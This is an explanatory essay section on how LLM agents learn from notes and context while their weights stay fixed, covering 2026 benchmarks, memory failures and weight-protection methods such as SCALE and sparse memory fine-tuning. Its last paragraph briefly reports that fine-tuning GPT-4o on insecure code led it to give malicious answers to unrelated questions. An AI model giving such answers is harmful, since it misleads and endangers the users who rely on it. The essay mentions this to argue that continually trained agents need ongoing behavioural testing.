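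## Agents that learn from notes while their weights stay fixed

A model can use information that was never in its training data if someone puts it in the prompt. Supporters of scaling can make this their best reply to the evidence on forgetting. If a large enough model can learn what it needs from its prompt, documents it looks up and its own notes, nobody has to change its weights while it is in use, and new material can't damage old abilities. If the model writes down something wrong, someone can delete it.

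### How a coding agent learns a new repository

A language model uses its weights w and its context c, which is all the text currently available to it, to compute P(t | c, w), the probability that the next token is t. Unlike fine-tuning, in-context learning changes this probability by changing c while w stays fixed.

Suppose a coding agent starts work on an unfamiliar software project. It fixes a bug, runs the tests with the usual command and gets an error. After reading several files, it discovers that the tests need a local database, finds the script that starts one and gets the tests to pass. The commands and their results stay in the model's context. The next time the agent runs the tests, the model can draw on that record, which makes the right command much more probable. If someone deletes the record, the probability returns to exactly its former value. Fine-tuning can be reversed this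 exactly only if the developer has kept the old weights, for example by training a removable adapter.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a new session usually starts with an empty one. The agent therefore needs external memory, such as a file of notes. For example, before a session ends, the agent writes down that the database script has to run before the tests. The program that runs the agent saves this note and puts it into the context when the next session starts. If the team later replaces the script and the outdated note causes an error, the agent has to trace the error to the note and correct it.

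*MRFoundry* (2026), a system for research on MRI scans, guards against outdated notes by storing each lesson with its evidence, its scope and the conditions for rechecking it. According to *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026), Voyager keeps a library of tested programs, ExpeL keeps general insights from past attempts, and MemGPT lets the model move facts between its context and an outside store. In all four systems the model still decides each step, so good notes can't make up for poor judgement in using them.

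*CLIN* (2023) describes an early agent that improved at simple science tasks in a simulated world by keeping notes between attempts, while its weights stayed fixed. Notes from earlier tasks raised its score on the first attempt at a new task by 13 points, and updating them over further attempts added another 7.

### Measuring the gain from experience

A high score doesn't show that an agent has learned anything, because a stronger model may have known more at the start. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) therefore ran each agent twice on the same series of problems, once letting it keep its experience and once resetting it after every problem. The six series cover software engineering, radio signals, disease outbreaks, database queries, poker and sales forecasts. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page gives a total of 301 problems.

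The problems in each series share a hidden structure. In the database series, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews stored under obscure names, with prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. An agent that remembers the layout needs fewer queries. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, which makes some of the agent's knowledge wrong.

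The gain on each problem is the reward with experience minus the reward after a reset. To compare different series, the researchers divide the average gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (r_kept − r_reset) / (r_max − r_reset).

An agent that averages 0.40 with resets and 0.55 with experience, out of a maximum of 1, gains 0.15 of a possible 0.60, so its normalised gain is 25%. The table compares two ways of keeping experience and gives 95% confidence intervals.

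| Model | Gain with the whole history in context | Gain with a notepad |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 7.8% ± 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% ± 3.8 | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | 9.4% ± 3.0 |

The best result leaves three quarters of the room for improvement unused, though nobody knows how much of that any learner could use. Elaborate memory systems mostly did no better than keeping the model's whole history. One called ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and cost $62.80 per run, against $18.40 for the same model with its whole history. In *Beyond Static Intelligence*, a talk about the benchmark, Asawa (2026) warned that the series may be too short to show the limits of keeping the whole history.

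He also described two typical failures. An agent forecasting sales learned that its first forecast was too high and its second too low, then went back to the first instead of trying something in between. Another agent had relevant results in its notepad but dismissed them as belonging to a different study.

Asawa and colleagues also split the gain into two parts. The gain on the first problem after a change, such as the database migration, measures stability, because the agent has had no feedback on the new conditions and can only use what it already knew. The gain on later problems, before the next change, measures plasticity. Sonnet 4.6 was the most stable with a notepad, but it adapted better to new information with its whole history. GPT-5.4 with its whole history showed almost no stability, so nearly all of its gain came from repeated practice under the current conditions. Agents whose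 weights never change therefore show a stability–plasticity trade-off similar to the one French traced to shared weights.

The choice of tasks also affects how useful memory appears. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) built series of coding, research and reasoning tasks in which later tasks reuse solutions or evidence from earlier ones, and compared them with ordinary series, where such overlap isn't guaranteed. Memory often helped little on the ordinary series, and it sometimes made agents worse. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models and found that every form of memory beat having none. But adding a separate memory system to an agent's built-in notes lowered its score in 11 of 50 cases.

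### Whether stronger models gain more

On Continual Learning Bench, Opus 4.7 gained less from experience than Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained less than Gemini 3 Flash. If scale solved this problem, larger models should gain more. The developers don't publish parameter counts, but they sell Opus and Pro as the more capable models. The difference between the Claude models could be chance, because their intervals overlap, but the Gemini intervals don't. Newer models might do better. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 still led Snorkel AI's published copy of the leaderboard in September 2026, but that copy doesn't show whether anyone had tested their successors.

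In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on machine-learning projects limited to 30 minutes each. When the models started each project without experience from earlier ones, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at about 80 out of 100. When they kept that experience, their final scores were 0.9 and 0.8 points lower, while Sonnet 4.6 gained 7.6 points from a starting score of 70.3.

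Stronger models may gain less because they have less left to improve. But Kimi K3 and GPT-5.4 also gained almost nothing, despite starting only about three points above Sonnet, so the pattern depends heavily on one model. Most of the comparisons also rest on a single pair of runs. The evidence that experience saved time is clearer. Agents with experience led by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through a project, but by only 1.2 at the deadline.

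Models that are equally good at single tasks can also differ in how they handle a long series. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents up to 40 tasks from one repository in a continuous session. When they started each task fresh, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro all solved between 50% and 54% of the tasks. In the continuous session, Opus and GPT stayed within a percentage point of those scores, while DeepSeek lost more than five points. All three inspected 24% to 32% fewer files in the continuous session, so they reused what they had learned about the code, but this didn't make them more accurate.

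More capable models still tend to complete more tasks. On *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which sets series of five linked professional assignments, Opus 5 completed 47.7% of the assignments and GPT-5.6 Sol 33.2%. These scores don't separate learning from initial ability, because the test did not compare the agents with versions that started fresh. *ContinualSkillBench* found that working through tasks in sequence generally helped, but the benefit varied widely by model and subject.

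### Long histories, bad notes and lost detail

Froger and colleagues raised the context window limit in their coding test from 200,000 tokens to a million, so that agents could keep their full history instead of summarising it. Every model did worse. Compared with starting fresh, GPT-5.4 lost 4.3 points, Opus 4.6 lost 7.1 and DeepSeek lost 15.1. Evidently, a long unedited history can do more harm than the loss of detail from summarising.

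Saved errors are harder to spot than missing information. In the same study's tests of personal assistants, one agent wrote a script to fetch a user's contacts that stopped at 130 records. The agent saved the script and reused it in later tasks without checking whether the list was complete. Across 1,574 runs, agents with scripts of this kind succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for those whose scripts checked that they had everything. The comparison is observational, so harder tasks may account for some of the difference.

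A correct lesson from one kind of task can hurt an agent's performance on another. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) gave agents several families of code-repair tasks. Storing lessons separately for each family gave average performance 0.063 higher than one shared memory and 0.055 higher than a memory that never changed. By these figures, adding lessons to a shared memory was slightly worse than not learning at all. The cause resembles interference between weights, but it is much easier to fix because a developer can sort notes by task.

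Better training may fix some of these weaknesses. Froger and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning in long, continuous sessions and then froze its weights. On coding tasks of a kind it had not trained on, continuous sessions lowered its score by 6.0 points, compared with 21.9 for a version trained on separate tasks. This supports the scaling view because it suggests that developers can teach a model, before release, to manage its experience.

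Some knowledge may not fit into notes. In Continual Learning Bench, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both gained less from a notepad than from the full history, so their notes had probably left out something useful. In a 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared learning from notes to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions. A language is also hard to capture in notes. One experiment in teaching Korean to a model used 60 billion tokens of text, enough to fill a million-token window 60,000 times. Searching that text for a few relevant pages would not make an agent fluent, because fluent writing depends on thousands of patterns at once.

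A note also helps only if the agent realises it needs the note. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* proposes testing three abilities that recalling a fact on request doesn't require: using new facts when they are only indirectly relevant, combining them with older knowledge, and revising beliefs they make obsolete.

### Adding weights and protecting old ones

In the Korean experiment, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025, *SCALE*) made a model wider and trained only the added weights. In an ordinary layer, each unit combines signals from all the units in the layer before it. If x is the signal from the old units and u the signal from the new ones, the old units in the next layer would normally receive Wx + Vu, where W holds the original weights and V the added ones. SCALE freezes W and fixes V at zero, so the old units compute exactly what they did before, while the new units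 still receive signals from the old ones. Sutton and Javed's proposed solution also relies on new units, but would have the network learn which old weights to protect.

The researchers tested three versions on Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The first kept V at zero throughout. The second trained some of the V weights, and the third switched between protected and trainable routes for each token. The table gives average benchmark scores for the first and third.

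| Method | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 47.1 | 51.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 42.8 | 57.2 |
| SCALE with V fixed at zero | 46.1 | 53.1 |
| SCALE with switching | 46.5 | 55.5 |

The switching version avoided 85% of the damage to English and kept 72% of the improvement in Korean. English scores fell slightly even with V at zero, because the model's final prediction adds the new units' contribution to that of the old ones. Switching protected old knowledge much less well in a test on the invented biographies that Zheng and colleagues had used. A 160-million-parameter model with switching answered all the old questions correctly for the first 4,000 steps of new training, but only 36.9% of them at the end. Adding units for every new subject would also make the model larger and more expensive to run.

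Sparse memory fine-tuning instead changes only a few existing weights. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues tested it in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), using a model with about 1.3 billion parameters in which one layer is a large table of memory slots. Each token uses only a few slots. The method updates only the slots that the new text uses unusually often compared with ordinary pretraining text, so slots that help with grammar everywhere stay fixed. After the model learned a set of new facts, its score on older questions fell by 11%. LoRA and full fine-tuning taught the model about as much but lowered that score by 71% and 89%. Even an 11% loss would soon add up if it recurred with each round of learning.

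*Nested Learning* (Behrouz et al., 2025), from Google, describes a design called Hope, in which some blocks of weights update often and others rarely. The fast blocks can absorb recent text, while the slow ones keep what has proved useful over a longer period. At 1.3 billion parameters, Hope did better on average than a standard transformer of the same size across tests of language modelling and common-sense reasoning. Those results show that the design works as a language model, but not that it could keep learning for years without losing what it knew.

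All three methods are promising at around a billion parameters, far fewer than the best models of 2026 have. Protection might be easier in larger models because they have more room for new knowledge, but none of these experiments varied model size enough to test this.

### The dispute over continual weight learning

Some people argue on practical grounds that notes and retraining could be enough. A frozen model needs to handle only what has happened since its last training, and developers can then train the next model on that material, together with the old data that prevents forgetting. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has come close to this position. Transformer quotes him in 2026 as saying that existing techniques might scale up to general AI "with some innovation", though he also saw a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas were still missing. He did not say whether continually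 updating a model's weights was one of them.

Beren Millidge, who co-wrote the Zyphra study of plasticity loss, considers the problem serious but probably not fatal. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a September podcast, he was asked what technical obstacle could leave the world without superintelligence in 2036. He named poor generalisation combined with a failure to solve continual learning, but thought that outcome unlikely.

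Other researchers think that an agent with notes isn't really learning. The announcement of the *Workshop on Towards Test-Time Continual Learning Agents*, planned for the 2026 NeurIPS AI conference, contrasts prompting and memory with "genuine internal learning". It argues that today's agents don't improve from repeated mistakes, which is too strong, since agents on several of these benchmarks did improve with experience. Asawa is more careful. He favours changing the weights, but as a research hypothesis, and suggests that developers train models to learn continually from the start instead of adapting finished ones.

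Transformer reports that Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, goes further and thinks fixed weights prevent language models from producing truly new ideas on their own. In 2026, models with fixed weights helped solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades, which is strong evidence against his view. A model evidently doesn't need to change its weights to discover something, although it may need to change them to build on the discovery for years.

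Part of the disagreement is about definitions, and *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* lists what counts as continual learning among the open questions. But how an agent learns also matters in practice. Periodic retraining works well for public knowledge, which every user of the next model can share. It is less suited to what an agent learned last week about one company's private code, so the company has to rely on notes or train its own copy. A copy that kept training would also be harder to keep safe. Fine-tuning on insecure code made GPT-4o give malicious answers to unrelated questions, so a company whose agent trained on its own work every day would have to keep testing the agent's behaviour as well as the code it writes.
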